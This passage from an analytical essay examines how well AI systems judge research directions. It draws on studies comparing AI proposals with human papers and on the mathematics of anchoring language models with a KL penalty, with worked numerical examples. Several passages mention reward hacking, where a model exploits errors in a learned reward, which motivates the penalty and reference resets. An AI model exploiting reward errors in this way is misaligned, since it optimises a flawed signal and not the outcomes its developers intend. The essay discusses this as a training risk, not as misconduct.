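The human level is a demanding standard, partly because each human paper had many more possible matches. An area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers, while each set of AI proposals contained 300 documents. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers generated up to 17 times as many proposals, but agreement leveled off well below the human level. Human authors had other advantages, though. An author finishing a paper in August could read papers from the spring, which the AI systems could not, and one laboratory may have published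 several closely related papers.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI systems fall further short in choosing concrete approaches than in finding research directions. They report separate figures for two of the models, which the table averages over the four areas and different amounts of guidance. Each figure is the share of human papers with a match on one part of the idea, such as the direction or the approach.

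| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

DeepSeek's model reached about 8 percent of the human level on problems, 5 percent on approaches and 1 percent on research plans. The shortfall of Meta's Llama 4 Scout was more even across the parts. The conclusion that AI systems mainly lack concrete approaches therefore fits DeepSeek's model much better than Llama 4 Scout.

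The stronger evidence that AI systems can find research directions uses broader categories. In automated research, the researchers labeled every document with its task and method. When the DeepSeek model received assigned topics and could read earlier proposals, it covered nearly all the tasks and methods that human researchers used, but only about half of the combinations of task and method, weighted by how common they were. So the model could find the general areas where people worked, but it had more trouble finding the particular problems and the most trouble with how to solve them.

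One of the study's examples concerns large models that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Loading a new expert is slow on a computer with little memory. A 2026 paper dealt with this by training the large model to reuse experts it had used recently. An AI model instead proposed predicting which experts the large model would need and loading them early. This proposal counts as a miss on approach, although it is sensible to try and the comparison doesn't show that it would work less well. Another proposal from the same AI model matched the paper's solution.

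Zhong and colleagues say that agreement with a community is different from quality. Their data support this, because Llama 4 Scout's proposals agreed most often with human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. The proposals may have been vague enough to resemble many papers.

Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without knowing which were AI proposals and which came from 2026 papers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 for overall quality and 58 for presentation, compared with 49 and 63 for the human documents. The largest gap was in expected success, at 50 against 71. This fits the researchers' conclusion that approaches and plans are the weak part of the AI proposals.

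However, the comparison favors the human documents. They describe only projects that went well enough for someone to write a paper. The reviewers also guessed that AI had written 86 percent of the AI proposals and 39 percent of the human documents, so any prejudice against AI could have lowered the AI proposals' scores.

Low agreement could mean that AI systems had found good ideas that people overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues separated proposals that matched a human paper from those that didn't. The gap in expected success was 15 points for the matching proposals and 26 for the others. The researchers conclude that the unusual proposals were mostly weaker.

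That is probably right on average, but the test can't identify the exceptions. The reviewers belong to roughly the same community whose choices the study uses as its standard, and scientists tend to rate unfamiliar ideas as less likely to be true. The only way to find out whether the reviewers missed anything would be to carry out some of the unmatched proposals.

### Imitation and outcome feedback

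These studies use different signals of what makes research worthwhile. The table orders the signals from imitation, where a system learns to predict what scientists think or do, to outcome feedback.

| Signal | What it records | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | What one scientist thinks of an idea | Imitation |
| Community choices | Which projects scientists pursued and wrote up | Mostly imitation |
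| Citations | Which finished work other scientists mentioned | Partly imitation, partly outcome feedback |
| Experimental results | Whether an approach worked or a finding held up | Outcome feedback |

The research community's choices contain a little information about outcomes, because scientists often abandon failed projects without writing them up. A system trained to match published work would therefore learn what people wanted to try, with some of the failures removed. Zhong and colleagues used these choices only as a test, but another developer could use the same comparison as a training reward.

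Citations contain more information about outcomes, because researchers who try a new method may cite it if it works and drop it if it fails. But authors also cite papers because reviewers expect it or because everyone else does. Suppose a paper receives 50 citations, 10 from people who used its method successfully and 40 from people who mention it in an introduction. A model trained on the total can't distinguish this paper from one that 40 people used successfully and 10 mentioned.

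Tong and colleagues provide some evidence that their model learned about popularity. Training on citations alone raised its accuracy from 78.1 to 86.3 percent at predicting which of two papers had received more attention online, mostly in news and on social media. Such attention is weak evidence that a finding is correct.

The model also became better at predicting which papers reviewers at the machine learning conference ICLR had rated higher, with accuracy rising from 76.8 to 88.5 percent. Reviewers score a paper before other researchers have had much chance to build on it, so a good part of what the model learned from citations must have been visible to experts early on. This could be real quality, or a taste that reviewers and citing authors share. The test was also easy, because it compared papers from the top and bottom tenth of the ratings and excluded those reviewers disagreed on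 most.

Citations probably become more like outcome feedback as a paper ages. In the first year, few people have had time to repeat an experiment or build on a method, so a citation often means the work looked interesting. After ten years, others have had many chances to find the paper's faults. Developers who want to train on outcomes have a reason to use older papers, but those papers reflect older methods and problems.

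Scientific Judge scores a new idea by predicting how the scientific community would receive a paper on it. Its scores therefore count as imitation of the community's judgment, even though the citations it learned from partly reflected how ideas turned out. Scientific Thinker received thousands of these scores but no results from tests of its own ideas.

Experimental results can contradict expert opinion in a way that more ratings can't. Zhong and colleagues cite research by Chenglei Si and others in which experts first rated language models' ideas higher than human ideas, but the gap narrowed once people carried the ideas out. A system trained on the first ratings would have learned to overvalue ideas from models like itself.

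A scientist choosing a project has to judge more than a successful experiment can show. An experiment can show that a new method halves the memory a model needs. Whether saving memory was the best use of a year's work depends on what else the laboratory could have done and what other people needed, which the experiment did not measure.

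## What the human cases imply for how strongly to anchor AI

The studies of mentors, aging scientists and the deaths of star scientists followed people, and the three studies of AI research judgment did not compare systems with different anchor strengths. None of them tested whether lessons from scientists' careers apply to AI systems, so any advice drawn from them about anchoring AI is an inference by analogy. The mathematics of anchoring is better supported, and it shows what developers have to decide.

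### How the penalty works

Developers usually anchor a language model with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as Tong and colleagues did. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to control theory and its first use on language models to 2019. Training tries to maximize this quantity:

J = E[r(x)] − β × D(π, π0)

Here x is something the model could choose, such as a research topic, and π(x) is how often the model chooses it. The anchor, π0(x), is how often experts would choose it. The estimated reward is r(x), and E[r(x)] is its average over the model's choices. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model chooses exactly as the experts do and grows as their choices differ:

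D(π, π0) = Σ π(x) × log(π(x) / π0(x))

The number β sets the price of leaving the anchor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution has a simple form:

π(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Each option's share under the experts is multiplied by a factor that grows with its estimated reward, and Z rescales the results so they add up to 1.

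As a made-up example, suppose experts spend 70 percent of their effort on a field's core topic, 25 percent on an adjacent one and 5 percent on a new one. Suppose also that the results so far suggest the new topic is the most rewarding.

| Topic | Experts' share | Estimated reward | Model's share at β = 2 | Model's share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 70% | 1 | 63% | 13% |
| Adjacent | 25% | 1.5 | 29% | 35% |
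| New | 5% | 2 | 7% | 52% |

At β = 2, the core topic's weight is 0.70 × exp(0.5), or 1.15. The adjacent topic's weight is 0.53 and the new topic's is 0.14. The total is 1.82, so the core topic's share of the model's choices is 1.15/1.82, or 63 percent. With this strong anchor, the new topic's share rises only from 5 to 7 percent, although its estimated reward is twice the core topic's. With the weak anchor, its share is more than half.

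The model would choose the new topic as often as the core one only if the new topic's estimated reward were higher by about 5.3 at β = 2, but by only 0.66 at β = 0.25, so the anchor is eight times as strong at β = 2.

Korbak and his coauthors interpret the anchor as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the reward term only a "pseudo-likelihood." The formula gives an estimated reward of 2 the same weight whether it comes from one experiment or a hundred, while a sensible scientist would move further from their prior belief after a hundred. To get the same behavior from a model, developers would have to lower β as results accumulate, or reduce the reward estimates for topics that few people have tested.

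A topic that the experts never choose has π0 = 0, and the model will never choose it either, because zero times any reward is zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the same condition in terms of the penalty, which becomes infinite if the model gives such an option any probability. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, but *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that many correct answers are so improbable that they won't appear in a realistic number of attempts. If a model proposes an idea once in a million tries, training could in principle make the idea common, but someone would first have to obtain it and find out that it works.

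### When the estimates are wrong

The right anchor strength depends on how far developers can trust the estimated rewards. Suppose the estimates for the core and adjacent topics are right, but the new topic is worth 0.5 instead of the estimated 2. The true average reward is then 1.11 for the strongly anchored model and 0.92 for the weakly anchored one. If the new topic is worth 2, as estimated, the averages are 1.22 and 1.69, respectively.

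With these numbers, the weak anchor gains 0.47 when the estimate is right and loses 0.19 when it is wrong, so it is the better choice if the estimate is more than about 29 percent likely to be right. This threshold is low because a wrong estimate does little harm in the example. If a wrong estimate meant a true value of −3, perhaps because the work would damage expensive equipment, the threshold would be about 79 percent.

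High estimates deserve extra suspicion because when a system scores thousands of ideas, the ones at the top include many that it happened to overrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, justifies the penalty on these grounds, since a model that only maximizes a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kinds of output developers used to train the scoring system. Scientific Thinker needs this protection because its rewards came from a judge of citations.

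### Staying close to the experts

The students of future prizewinners provide the best human argument for a strong anchor, because their early citation counts were a misleading guide to how their work would turn out. This suggests that an AI system should not abandon expert judgment because of a few years of disappointing results, at least where good work takes a long time to succeed. Ding and colleagues' finding that new professors benefited from overlap with their advisor's research also supports a strong anchor, but less strongly, because an AI system doesn't need to win grants.

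The most successful protégés seem to have kept their mentors' standards more than their topics. This suggests that an AI system should hold closely to experts' standards and methods and more loosely to their topics. The usual penalty can't do this, because it applies the same β to every aspect of a project.

The mathematics does allow separate settings. The derivation in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* splits the divergence into two parts, which for research would be:

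D(project) = D(topic) + average D(approach, given the topic)

Developers could put a small penalty on the first part, the choice of topic, and a large one on the second, the choice of approach. A model might then move freely from yeast to other fungi while still using the controls that a good yeast biologist would demand. This is an inference from the mentor studies and the formula. Its weakness is that experts have made few choices about how to approach a new topic, so the second part of the anchor is least reliable where it matters most.

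The main objection to staying close to expert opinion is that experts can all be wrong in the same way. A system strongly anchored to machine learning researchers' pre-2012 opinions would have kept deep learning near the bottom of its list for a while even after the ImageNet result, much as the new topic in the example rises by only two percentage points. Collecting more ratings wouldn't have helped, because most of the new raters would have held the same opinion.

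### Loosening the anchor as results come in

A middle course is to start with a strong anchor and weaken it as reliable feedback on outcomes accumulates. Human careers often follow this pattern. Protégés' new topics tended to bring success late in their careers, and the most successful physicists moved away from their old work in small steps.

The order of events in the human cases carries over to AI, but the number of years doesn't. A system that writes and tests computer programs might get thousands of results in a day, while one that designs clinical trials might wait years for a single result. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect such differences to persist, because AI is making ideas easy to produce while physical tests remain expensive. If they are right, a developer should weaken the anchor much sooner in programming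 than in medicine.

Developers can weaken an anchor by lowering β, or by keeping β and periodically replacing the reference model with the current model. The two methods give the same result if the estimated rewards stay the same and each round of training reaches its best solution. In the example, eight rounds at β = 2, with a new reference model after each, give the same 13, 35 and 52 percent as one round at β = 0.25.

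In practice, how the anchor is loosened seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets of the reference model against a schedule for lowering β that would in theory match them. In these tests on language models, the schedule did better than a fixed β, but the resets did better still. According to the paper, each new reference keeps the model near outputs that the scoring system had already judged well in the previous round, while a lower β lets the model move anywhere.

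Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a fixed anchor can fail even while the average reward rises steadily. They construct a problem in which a standard training method begins with at least a one-in-six chance of producing the best answer, but that answer becomes extremely rare during training because other fairly good answers crowd it out. The model learns from its own attempts, so progress then stalls for a very long time. A penalty for leaving the original model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the best answer has nearly vanished. If the anchor is reset regularly, the penalty can be strong in every round and the model still reaches the best answer in the end.

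The proof covers a simplified setting with known rewards, and research projects are far messier. Still, the proof weakens the assumption that developers must choose between anchoring an AI's judgment strongly and letting it move far from its starting point.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers that report better performance without it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the case for dropping it often applies to models with no supervised training on examples. That paper keeps the penalty, with periodic resets, partly to stop its model from learning from spurious rewards. Teaching a model research judgment would involve supervised training on experts' ratings and very noisy rewards, so I expect the advice in *Scaling Up RL* to fit it better.

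Resets carry their own risk. If developers run eight rounds on the same estimates without collecting new results, the model counts the same evidence eight times and ends up spending 52 percent of its effort on the new topic, even if that topic is really worth 0.5. It would be safer to reset only after new experiments and to keep the original ratings so that someone can check how far the system has moved.

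A more serious problem is that a model with a strong anchor produces few of the results that would justify weakening it. At β = 2, the model in the example chooses the new topic about 7 times in 100. If a reliable estimate requires 30 results on that topic, the model will have to complete about 400 projects. Judging the results by citations would make the wait longer, since citations were slow to reflect the shift to deep learning. Developers could set aside some projects for testing unfavored topics regardless of the anchor, although this would take up a lot of research time in fields where each test takes a year.

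### Using several different anchors

Developers could train AI on groups of experts who disagree, instead of deciding how closely to follow one group. Trainees with two dissimilar mentors tended to do well, and so did newcomers who brought outside research into a field after its star scientist died. An AI system, or a set of systems, might therefore judge research better after learning from experts with different training.

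The result depends heavily on how developers combine the experts. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution for a model that is penalized for its distance from each of several anchors. Together, the penalties act like a penalty for distance from one combined anchor, made by raising each anchor's probabilities to the power of that anchor's weight and multiplying the results.

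Suppose one panel gives the core, adjacent and new topics 70, 25 and 5 percent, and another gives them 20, 30 and 50 percent. With equal weights, the combined anchor gives the new topic about 20 percent, while a plain average would give it 27.5 percent. If the first panel instead gives the new topic nothing, the average is 25 percent, but the combined anchor gives it zero, and the model can never choose it.

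The standard penalty gives every panel a veto, so adding a second panel to make the system more open-minded could have the opposite effect. Averaging the panels or training a separate system on each avoids the veto. Separate systems are closer to how human science works, since two students of different mentors don't have to agree before either can start a project.

The human evidence for several anchors is also mixed, since Wuestman and colleagues found that diverse mentorship was a gamble for students. An AI developer can tolerate that gamble better than a student can, because one of ten systems may fail without ending anybody's career. Confirming that the panels differ is harder, because biologists from ten countries may have read the same textbooks and journals. Ten anchors would then be little better than one.

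### One anchor in many laboratories

Each scientist in the human studies learned from a few mentors, and different scientists had different mentors. An AI system, however, may advise thousands of laboratories from the same anchor. An anchoring strength that would suit a single learner can therefore be a poor choice for the whole field.

Weakening the anchor makes the laboratories' choices more varied, but only up to a point. If two laboratories each drew a topic at random from the experts' shares in the example, they would choose the same one 56 percent of the time. If both followed the model, the figure would be 49 percent at β = 2 and 41 percent at β = 0.25, but 94 percent at β = 0.1, because nearly every laboratory would then work on the new topic. Korbak and his coauthors call the extreme case distribution collapse. With no penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring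 option, even if every score is correct.

The laboratories would also agree more if each took the model's top recommendation instead of a random draw. At β = 2 they would all choose the core topic, and at β = 0.25 they would all choose the new one. If the estimate for the new topic were wrong, they would all make the same mistake. Weakening a shared anchor can therefore replace one uniform choice with another. To keep a field varied, developers would probably need different systems with separately estimated rewards, or a rule that spreads recommendations across topics.

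Research on scientists who use AI gives some reason to worry about this. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Using a language model, they identified about 311,000 papers, less than 1 percent, that applied AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

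Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of topics by converting each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which represents a point in space. They then measured how far the most distant paper in each batch of papers was from the batch's center. The typical distance was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI, and the gap appeared in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that many groups were working in parallel on the same popular problem.

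The difference is small, and some of it may come from wording. Two papers that describe training a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about tumors and the other about glaciers. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, so their result doesn't show that any science as a whole has become narrower. They also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

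Most importantly, the study covered human users of AI tools, so it is not evidence about AI research judgment. Common methods in its data include support vector machines, which sort data into classes and do not choose a scientist's projects. The study's explanation may still carry over. Where scientists used AI was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. Data-rich topics are also where an AI system would get the most outcome feedback. By inference, a system that loosens its anchor wherever results are plentiful could drift toward topics that are easy to measure, whether or not they matter more.

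Tomašev and colleagues describe the same danger for AI systems that learn in areas where rewards are clear and easy to obtain. They also say that researchers disagree about how serious the loss of variety in science could become, and that this loss is less of a problem in well-established subfields.

### Systems built to look elsewhere

Several authors argue that developers should build AI to explore outside a field's current framework. Djajadikerta's essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* warns of "hypernormal science," in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions. He thinks an AI system can judge its own ideas only by how well they agree with existing science. His example is William Farr, who found in the nineteenth century that cholera killed more Londoners at low elevations and blamed bad air. A model trained on Farr's records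 could have predicted the next outbreak well, but it could not have found the waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything about microbes. In the formula, the right explanation had π0 = 0.

Djajadikerta also considers using no expert anchor. The best case for this is AlphaZero, which learned chess from only the rules and millions of games against itself, and reached a superhuman level within a day. But every chess game ends with a clear result, and science often has nothing comparable. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an invisible medium for light and Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known experiments about equally well, so outcome feedback could not have distinguished them.

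In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) is more optimistic about models that learn from existing research. He accepts that their training data comes from current frameworks, but notes that it also contains abandoned theories. One of his examples is a recent theory of how wings produce lift. Haithem Taha's group built it on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight never applied. Mabrok proposes AI systems that match forgotten ideas with current problems, group a field's unexplained failures, rebuild a science from different starting assumptions, translate results into other mathematical languages, or challenge the assumptions behind research proposals.

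Matching old ideas with new problems looks the most practical of these, because the ideas are already in the training data and an anchored model can access them. The results of rebuilding a science from other assumptions would be much harder to judge, since nobody would know which theories were worth testing experimentally. Mabrok offers arguments and historical cases but no tests of such systems, and he warns that AI could just as easily entrench current frameworks by making them more productive.

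Other proposals change the reward. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page for Hao and colleagues' study, calls for AI tuned to surprise and able to gather new kinds of observations. Surprise alone would be a risky reward because false findings, such as polywater, can also be surprising. Tomašev and colleagues suggest funding directions that most researchers don't favor, while remaining able to stop unproductive ones. This resembles setting aside projects for unfavored topics, and it would produce outcome feedback that an anchored system can't get otherwise.

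### Taking no setting from human careers

Scientists' careers may also be no guide to the right value of β. The human evidence gives this view some support. Angrist and Diederichs' results cast doubt on whether good mentors help at all, the pivot penalty seemed to reverse in machine learning after AlexNet, and a developer could find a study to justify almost any setting.

The analogy also fails in more basic ways. Mentors pass on methods as well as topics, but a model trained on ratings learns only from verdicts. Xing and colleagues found that a moderate distance between a protégé's topics and the mentor's was best. That finding can't be converted into a value of β, because the usual penalty limits how far all of a model's choices move, not just its choice of topics.

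Status and funding can also make a scientist cautious or bold for reasons unrelated to the research. Mabrok points out that an AI system has no career to protect and no funding agency to please, but he probably overstates how free this makes it. An expert might rate a risky project low because its failure would ruin a student's job prospects, and a system trained on that rating would learn the caution without having the reason for it.

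Finally, a scientist has one career, while developers can copy a model, retrain it or run many versions in parallel. If a weakly anchored copy fails, they can go back to the earlier version. They can also keep both a strongly anchored copy and a weakly anchored one, so they don't need to find the one strength of anchoring that works best on average. They don't need to wait for a generation to retire, but replacing a model may still not remove its biases if the old model rates the examples that train the new one. The old model would then resemble Akerlof and Michaillat's evaluators, who favor successors who agree with them.

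These differences are good reasons not to copy numbers from human careers, but weaker reasons to ignore the human record altogether. Developers have to choose some anchor strength anyway, and there is no better reason to trust a default setting. Some of scientists' difficulties also come from research itself. Results arrive late, failed projects leave few records, and nobody learns the value of an idea that nobody tries. I expect an AI system to face these difficulties as well, though this is also an inference.

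An experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could train copies of a model on the same expert ratings with different anchor strengths, then carry out the projects each copy chooses in a field where tests are inexpensive. Partway through, they could change the conditions so that a method the experts disliked begins to work, and see which copies start choosing it. To test the analogy with human scientists, they would also have to predict the best anchor strength from human careers before they saw the results. Djajadikerta similarly proposes running populations of AI agents under different research conditions to study how scientific institutions work.
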